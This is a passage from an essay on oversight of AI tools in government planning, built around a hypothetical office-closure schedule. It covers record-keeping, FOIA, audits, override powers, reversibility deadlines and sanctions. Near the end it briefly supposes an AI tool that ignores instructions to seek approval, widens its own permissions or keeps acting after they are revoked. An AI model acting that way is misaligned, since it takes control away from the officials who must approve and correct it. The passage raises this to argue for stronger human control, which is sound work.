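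Plans drafted in the White House come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act. The Justice Department concluded in April 2026 that the Act was unconstitutional, but the White House counsel still told staff to preserve material related to their duties (Sneed, 2026, *White House tells court it’s preserving presidential records*). Staff had to keep text messages only in some cases, such as when the messages were the sole record of a decision, so each staff member has to judge whether another record exists.

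### Exemption 5

Even when an agency keeps a record, the public may not be able to see it. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records but exempts some from release. Exemption 5 covers internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including those that show officials deliberating before a decision. It is meant to let staff give candid advice without worrying about how it would look if published.

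HUD used the exemption to redact the SweetREX slides. One slide lists the tool's nine criteria, with "Exemption 5" marking where other material was removed. The next slide shows only the title "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" and "Exemption 5". The public therefore knows what the tool looked for but not how strict it was. For a criterion such as costs that "appear to outweigh" benefits, a small change in the threshold could add hundreds of rules to the deletion list.

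Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, says HUD claimed the exemption for AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" without any apparent precedent. She notes that the privilege is discretionary, so HUD could have released the papers. HUD also cited a separate privilege for presidential communications for some of the papers, and Harper attributes this to the involvement of DOGE's main office.

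HUD has a reasonable argument for withholding early drafts of a prompt, because they resemble an official's notes. Law360's *DHS Can Withhold Some Border Search Records, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Judge Tanya Chutkan, in a case about border searches of phones and laptops, held that an agency can claim the privilege without pointing to a final decision. HUD could therefore claim the privilege even if SweetREX never led to a rule.

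The same judge held that the privilege covers facts only when they are inextricably intertwined with opinions and deliberations, and that officials had not justified withholding a spreadsheet of facts about travellers. A list of the documents HUD fed to the model looks factual. The final instructions are harder to classify. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies can't use the exemption to withhold their "working law", the rules they actually apply. A threshold that a tool applied to more than 1,000 sections looks more like a working rule than like one colleague's advice to another. HUD would answer that the tool only made recommendations, so the dispute is again about who decided.

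#### Disclosure in the courts

The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) reported in September that no court had published a decision on whether officials' chats with AI are open to the public. Governments differ on whether to release them. Cities in Washington State released their logs, which showed that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham came word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas transport department also released conversations, but Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's.

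In the federal courts, a requester must first show that a chat is an "agency record", meaning that the agency created or obtained it and controls it. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* compares chats with browser histories, which an appeals court excluded in 2021 because the agencies hadn't used them and employees could largely delete them freely. A chat that produced a draft regulation is much more likely to qualify. In January 2026, Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records let the governor's office withhold some unshared chats as personal working papers, but not all the chats that staff had shared or reviewed in a pilot project. If other tribunals follow this approach, officials who want privacy will have a reason not to show their prompts to colleagues who might catch mistakes.

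Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department in June 2025 over requests it began making in March. On 1 October it filed a second suit against HUD, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* reports that this suit also concerns OPM's use of AI to summarise public comments on a rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss. In January OPM (2026) and the other agencies denied every allegation they didn't specifically admit, a standard first response that reveals little about their case.

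Delay can defeat a FOIA request even when no exemption applies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department takes an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, and that the backlog across the government is at a record high. If a coastal claimant requested the agency's prompts when the schedule came out, she might receive them about three months before her office closed, but only if the agency treated her request as simple and had no objections.

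### Evidence that the vendor holds

Part of the audit trail may belong to outside companies. Piernot describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources and software services, often run by different companies. Agencies' systems tend to log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the full prompt, the documents the service retrieved or the settings it used. The body legally required to explain the decision may therefore lack the evidence to do so.

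American disclosure law doesn't fill the gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't generally require an agency to obtain private documents it never acquired. If the benefits agency rents its tool, the supplier's hidden instructions to the model could have affected every date in the schedule without becoming a government record.

The best time for an agency to secure this evidence is before it signs the contract. Seattle requires that every generative AI product it approves allow the city to retrieve and export all prompts and outputs, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State. The University of Washington tells its staff that a prompt remains the university's record even when it is stored on another company's servers, which is much clearer than the National Archives' "not necessarily". Neither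 Seattle's rule nor the university's covers the model version or the supplier's instructions, so an agency would have to name both in the contract.

### Who can demand the record

The people who might examine a plan have very different powers. British and American law gives them roughly these:

| Auditor | What it can demand | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | Whatever the head of the agency allows | Works for the people who own the plan |
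| US inspector general | All the agency's records, and documents from outsiders by subpoena (a legal order) | The president can remove inspectors |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, if necessary by going to court | Can only recommend changes |
| UK National Audit Office | Documents and explanations from public bodies | May not question the merits of policy objectives |
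| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | Documents and witnesses, with powers like those of a High Court judge | Needs a complaint, normally through an MP, and can only recommend |
| US congressional committee | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Rarely acts against the wishes of its majority |
| Court | The agency's record, and in unusual cases testimony | Somebody with the right to sue must bring a case |
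| Hired outside auditor | Whatever the contract provides | The client chooses the questions and pays the bill |

The British rule that auditors may not question policy objectives wouldn't prevent an audit of the coastal closure. Moving everyone to regional centres is a policy, but the National Audit Office examines how well the agency carried it out, which includes closing an office two months before its replacement opens.

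Auditors' legal powers can prove weaker in practice than on paper. GAO sued for the records of Vice-President Dick Cheney's energy task force and lost in 2002, when a judge held that GAO's head had suffered no injury that entitled him to sue. Congress later passed a law to strengthen GAO's position. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including HUD's. Eight of them sued, and a federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

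An auditor also has to know what to ask for. Australia's Ombudsman could legally require documents from the departments behind Robodebt, yet he never saw the instructions given to their lawyers. An entry like the one for step 212 would help even if the agency kept most of its contents confidential, because the auditor could see from it which documents exist.

### What auditors have found

In an early example, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested each algorithm against the same requirements on governance, data and model quality, privacy, security and ethics. Three of the nine passed. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur, and the office for identity documents could not establish for itself whether a supplier's software judged passport photographs correctly. When the Court of Audit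 surveyed 70 government bodies in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register.

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the tax office had 43 AI models in use and, for about three-quarters of them, had not completed the ethics assessments its own policy required. A British parliamentary committee found in March 2025 that government bodies had published only 33 entries on the official register of algorithms.

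GAO has concentrated on counting AI uses and reviewing how agencies manage them. In July 2025 it reported that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. These figures come from the agencies' own inventories, which can be incomplete. FedScoop found that HUD's inventory doesn't list SweetREX. In January 2026 GAO examined how four agencies bought AI and recommended that they systematically collect lessons from each purchase. The same month, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from its AI chat tools.

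A requirement to hire an auditor evidently needs a public auditor to enforce it. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one that hadn't complied. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to their December 2025 report.

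These audits mostly check whether an agency has a list, a policy and a risk assessment. All three are worth having, but the benefits agency could pass every check with a schedule that left the coast without a service counter. Of the published audits described here, only the 2022 Dutch audit examined individual algorithms in depth, and none followed an AI-drafted plan from the first instruction to the signature.

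### How many steps to check

An auditor who examined the schedule itself would probably take a random sample of its steps. If 5% of the steps are wrong, the chance that *n* sampled steps are all sound is about 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so a sample of 59 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% of the steps are wrong, the sample must have 299 steps to give the same chance.

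These figures assume a very long plan. The schedule has only 600 steps, so each one she reads and finds sound makes the rest slightly more likely to contain an error, and the numbers drop to 56 and 235. She would need to read more steps if she missed some of the errors in them. In a very long plan, an auditor who notices only half the errors would need to read about 119 steps instead of 59.

The auditor also has to pick the steps herself, since an agency that chose them could leave out the embarrassing ones. It would make sense to read all 40 formal decisions and sample the other 560 steps.

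If a check of 59 of the schedule's 600 steps finds no errors, nearly 30 of the 600 could still plausibly be wrong. Counting errors also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as an unlawful threat to stop someone's benefits. If only one step is disastrous, a sample of 59 has about a 10% chance of including it.

Even a sample of 299 would give the auditor only a one in four chance of reading both steps that create the coastal gap. To find the missing home visits, she would have to look beyond the schedule and ask the coastal office's staff what they used to do.

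## Who can override the plan, and until when

An auditor who discovered the gap on the coast could report it, but usually couldn't order the agency to change the schedule. That takes an override, a decision by an authorised person to change, suspend or reject what the tool proposes or does. Several people can make one:

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Edit the draft or send it back | Others can reverse her edits |
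| Signatory | Refuse to sign some or all of the formal decisions | Most steps need no signature |
| Head of the agency | Withdraw the plan or hold any step | Can't cancel signed contracts for free |
| Minister or president | Direct the agency to change course | Must stay within the law, and may not be able to take a decision that a statute gives to another office |
| Legislature | Change the law or refuse the money | Slow, and its majority often supports the government |
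| Court | Suspend or annul a decision | Needs a claimant and a legal fault |

The reviewer's power is the easiest to use, since changing a date in a draft takes almost no effort. The head of the agency has the broadest practical power, because she can put any of the 600 steps on hold, including the 560 that no minister has to sign. But an override works only if the people carrying out the plan obey it, and at the humanities endowment they ignored the acting chairman's objections.

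Courts tend to act late. In the humanities case, the judge suspended the cancellations more than three months after the first notices went out, and ruled them unlawful after 13 months. If a coastal claimant sued on the day her office closed and also waited more than three months for a first order, the regional centre would already be open when she got it.

### When the supplier changes the tool

The company that supplies the tool can replace the model or rewrite its hidden instructions without any public decision. This does not alter a schedule the minister has already signed, but if a builder is late in month 6, the agency may ask the tool to rearrange the remaining steps. If the supplier has changed the model since the minister signed, the tool could also move steps unrelated to the builder, and officials might attribute all the changes to the delay.

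Some official rules treat such changes as a reason to check the tool again. In memorandum M-25-21, OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes after deployment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system covered by the directive gains analytical capabilities or starts to affect a different group of clients. Security patches don't require one, and neither does retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works. An agency can apply these criteria only if it knows about a change, and often only the supplier knows.

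A contract can require the supplier to tell the government when the tool changes. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires suppliers to give the department every release of their proprietary components. The government also keeps the right to test these components and to let outsiders audit them. For a planning tool, the contract could go further and freeze the version until the plan is complete, or require 30 days' notice of any change, including changes to hidden instructions, and give the government the right to refuse it. Urgent security patches would need an exception.

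Some agencies won't get these terms. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes procurement as one of the few ways governments can influence AI suppliers, but warns that reforms will fall short if they ignore how officials actually buy. A small agency that rents a popular model on standard terms has little bargaining power. It may do better with a less capable model that it can run on its own computers and leave unchanged.

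### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Suppose the operations manager has the right to hold any step of the plan, and a colleague mentions that the coastal office will close before its replacement opens. She can use that right only if she hears about the problem early enough to look into it before the office closes. She needs the terms of the lease and the builders' real completion date. She also needs staff who can draw up another schedule, somewhere for claimants to go in the meantime, and reasonable confidence that holding up a national programme won't end her career.

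GARP, an association of risk managers, makes a similar distinction in *Who May Command* (2026). It treats "human in the loop" as a position in a process, whereas command requires the power to intervene before an irreversible action and to revoke permission immediately.

An agency could easily lose, without noticing, the staff who can write a plan without the tool. If the tool drafts every plan for two years, the agency may stop replacing planners who leave, and the people who remain can reject a schedule but can't write one. The 2023 Canadian directive requires continuity plans in case higher-impact systems become unavailable. An agency also needs such a plan in case someone decides to stop using a tool that still works.

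Officials' fear of challenging colleagues or supervisors is harder to regulate. The chief lawyer in the Robodebt affair thought she wouldn't have been brave enough to press her colleague, and Polish job centre clerks worried about their supervisors. One partial remedy would be to let certain officials pause a step for ten days without their manager's permission. To go ahead sooner, the agency would have to overrule them openly and in writing.

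### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit list of powers. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

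The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The body must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when staff follow the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Even if these duties covered the schedule, they would do little to help anyone override it. The planning tool may finish its work in an hour. By month 9 people are carrying out the plan, so pressing the tool's stop button wouldn't delay any closures.

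OMB memo M-25-21 requires human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases". It also calls for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". People affected by AI-enabled decisions must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum safeguards, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

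The memorandum might apply to the closure through its effect on staff. It presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for dismissing or reassigning federal employees. If an American agency's tool picked which local staff to dismiss, the safeguards would apply unless an official explained in writing why that use didn't meet the definition. The staff might then get a human review of the tool's work, while the claimants who lose their counter would not.

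An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if complying would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She must put the reasons in writing and report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. She also has to promote AI use in the agency, so she isn't an ideal judge of whether a safeguard is an impediment.

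Canada's approach is the most useful for a plan because it considers whether officials can undo the result. The 2023 directive sets four levels:

| Level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
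| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that humans should be able to override the system at every level. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

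A questionnaire determines the level, and reversibility counts for less than it appears to in the table. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximum risk score is 169 points, and the whole section on impact accounts for 52 of them. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, though a system with such effects would normally score points elsewhere too.

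The deduction for good safeguards seems a more realistic problem. Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points lowers a department's risk score by 15%. A system with 98 points, or 58%, would drop to about 49%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. Careful consultation and good data could therefore remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision, although they don't make the decision any easier to undo.

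For systems that support policy decisions, which probably include the planning tool, the government's scope guide only suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily.

### Day 80, day 130 and day 160

Suppose work on the coastal closure begins at the start of month 5, and count the days from there. On day 90 the agency signs contracts to fit out the regional centre and move the files. It releases the local staff on day 120, and the lease on the coastal office ends on day 150, at the end of month 9. The centre opens around day 210. The head of the agency has the same legal power to stop the closure throughout, but what she can achieve with it changes:

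| She stops the closure on | What is left on the coast | What stopping costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 80 | The office and its staff | A new plan |
| Day 130 | An office without staff | Compensation to contractors, and perhaps months of hiring while the counter stays shut |
| Day 160 | Nothing | New premises and new staff, probably too late to open before the centre does |

On day 130 she could borrow clerks from a neighbouring office, unless they have already been released under the same schedule. By day 160 the best remaining choice may be to continue with the centre and send a van with a temporary counter.

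The deadlines for overriding the plan can fall earlier than the dates in the schedule. If the staff are entitled to 30 days' notice, their letters go out on day 90. If the landlord will renew the lease only up to 30 days before it ends, day 120 is the last guaranteed chance to keep the building. The schedule may not mention that date, because nobody has to do anything for the renewal option to lapse.

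To find the last day on which a review can usefully start, subtract the notice period and the time the review takes from the day the step takes effect. If a review takes ten days:

- contracts: 90 − 0 − 10 = day 80
- release of staff: 120 − 30 − 10 = day 80
- lease: 150 − 30 − 10 = day 110

A review that begins on day 110 could still save the building, but by then the staff will have had their letters for 20 days and the best of them may have found other jobs. Anyone who wants to keep the office working as it is should start the review by day 80.

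This suggests a method for the whole plan:

1. For each step, list the steps that have to happen first.
2. Mark every step that the agency can't undo, or can undo only at a cost or delay that claimants would notice.
3. Before each marked step, have a named official decide afresh whether to go ahead, using current facts. If she doesn't decide, the step waits.

The first part alone might have exposed the coastal gap. The tool's schedule released the staff on day 120 because their release did not depend on the centre opening. An official who had to list what must happen before the counter closes would probably include the opening of another counter. Adding that condition would keep the staff and the office until about day 210 and cost $40,000 in extra rent plus wages.

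The second part has to cover groups of steps as well as single ones. If the office has 12 clerks, releasing one lengthens the queue, but releasing all 12 closes the counter. An official who approved the departures one at a time might close the counter without ever approving the closure itself.

With three marked steps for each of the 30 offices, the agency would need 90 fresh decisions in 24 months. That is fewer than four a month, so it would have time to take each one seriously. Some would still become routine, given how rarely reviewers override. An official on day 120 will also feel pressure to continue because the agency has already signed the contracts, although that money may be gone whatever she decides.

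Waiting for approval is the wrong default for a few steps. If the old payment system shuts down on a Friday and nobody has approved the new one, 200,000 people may go unpaid. For these steps, the agency has to choose a safe state beforehand, such as keeping the old system on or repeating last month's payments. The safe state is the more useful part of the AI Act's rule about stopping, because a sudden halt can do more damage than the fault that prompted it.

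### Tools that carry out steps

Officials have time to reconsider a schedule when people have to carry it out, but that time can disappear if the AI tool carries it out itself. Suppose the agency connects the tool to its email, payroll and contract systems. The morning after the minister signs, the tool could send staff their letters, tell the landlord that the agency won't renew its lease, and order removal vans. Even if an official reversed these actions by lunchtime, staff would already have read their letters, so approval has to come before the tool acts.

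The Week's *Human-centric AI inside the UAE's strategy for safe government automation* (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility for India, where digital systems already play a large part in welfare. Agents could identify cases, gather evidence and recommend action, while humans remained responsible for consequential decisions. The article warns that a system that automatically cancelled benefits or denied pensions could magnify errors in identifying people.

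The agency should enforce approval through the tool's permissions, because a model may not follow a written instruction to ask first. If only the operations manager's account can dismiss staff, and the tool can't use that account, nobody loses a job until she acts. Each approval should cover one exact action, such as this letter to this landlord, and should lapse if the facts change. Withdrawing permission must also stop queued actions. GARP argues that a system which can widen its own permissions, or continue after someone revokes them, isn't under command "however many approval screens surround it".

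The EU's AI Act already bars action based on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for policing and migration where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for steps that end a public service, although two people who share a deadline and a manager may not check independently.

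Prior approval doesn't suit every action. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. Hardly anything in a schedule of office closures is that urgent. The tool could still send reminders and book meetings without approval, since a colleague can cancel a meeting.

### Goals, final decisions or appeals

Santoro thinks human review comes too late and wants governments to set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone. Governments would also decide in advance what should trigger a review or an automatic pause. Suppliers would have to show how their systems respect those limits before winning a contract.

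The coastal gap supports him. If an official had required at the start that every area have an open counter every month, and an ordinary program had checked the dates, nobody would have needed the time or courage to override the plan. Such a rule also protects all 30 areas, while an override helps only one office.

But the instruction to keep rent low was also an upstream goal, and it caused the trouble. Setting goals in advance gives democratic control only if someone with authority sets them, and that person often won't understand what a goal means until she sees the result. She could approve "keep rent low" in January without realizing that it would lead to a draft in March that closes the coast for two months to save $40,000. Nor would she foresee in January that a builder would go bankrupt in month 8. Santoro accepts part of this, since he doesn't want his limits to replace oversight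 and some of them are thresholds for human review.

Supporters of giving a human the final decision can point out that the law usually gives that power to a person, and that deciding who waits is a political choice. But the person may decide badly. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight that isn't meaningful may fail to protect people and could even make things worse for them.

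There is also a case for letting the software decide and giving people a strong right of appeal. For example, one tool sorts the 6,700 coastal claimants into those who can travel and those who need home visits. Checking every result at ten minutes each would take about 1,100 hours. If the tool wrongly denies visits to 300 people, half of them appeal, and another 250 people appeal without good reason, the agency has 400 appeals to hear. Giving each one a proper hour-long review would take 400 hours.

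The weakness is that 150 people were wrongly refused and didn't appeal. They are unlikely to be a random half of those wrongly refused. People who can't leave home, struggle to read official letters or have no relative to help are more likely to need a visit and less likely to ask for a review. Under Robodebt, people likewise had to prove the mistakes themselves. The agency could reduce the problem by telephoning everyone the tool refuses, though this would use up some of the saving.

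Appeals suit decisions about one person that an official can correct within days. They work badly for the schedule, because a claimant has no individual decision to appeal and an appeal panel can't reopen an office after the lease has ended. Good rules set in advance would settle most of the schedule, and officials could save their attention for the steps they can't undo. A human final decision matters most for those steps, even if it is imperfect.

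### Remedies and sanctions

A claimant who missed a payment because her counter was shut needs the money backdated, help with travel, or a visit at home. A ruling that the closure was unlawful would not directly give her any of these. M-25-21 at least addresses the process of getting a remedy, which should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the person harmed.

When one fault affects a whole group, the agency should correct it for everyone without waiting for complaints. It knows from its own files which 6,700 people used the coastal office. The Australian government did something similar with the Robodebt debts, but only after years.

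Compensation is harder to get for a bad plan than for an unlawful debt. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally bars claims for damages over an official's use of discretion or failure to use it, so a claimant who proved that nobody had chosen the order of closures would probably still lose. In Britain, the Ombudsman could only recommend compensation. An agency could avoid some of this difficulty by setting aside money in the plan for people harmed by the move, which would also give it a reason to harm fewer people.

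Sanctions often don't reach the people who made the decision. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an official who allows the use of AI that doesn't meet its safeguards. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine public bodies, and a fined agency pays with public money, possibly from the budget for its service counters. The 2023 Canadian directive goes further by providing for consequences for individuals as well as institutions and letting the Treasury Board use any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

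Sanctions for dishonesty are necessary but slow, as they were after Robodebt. It would be quicker to discipline an official who let a marked step go ahead without a recorded decision. An investigator could establish that breach in an afternoon and wouldn't have to prove that the official foresaw the harm. The same duty should apply to whoever gave the tool its goals, so that the head of property couldn't avoid discipline by leaving before month 9. Contracts could also penalise a supplier that changed the model without notice.

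Heavier penalties could also make officials hide problems, as fear may have done during Robodebt. Managers notice a delay at once, while harm to claimants is spread across thousands of people who may never complain. An official who stops the closure on day 80 may turn out to be wrong if the builders finish early. If she recorded sensible reasons, the agency shouldn't punish her for the cost of a new plan, or her colleagues will be slower to stop the next one.
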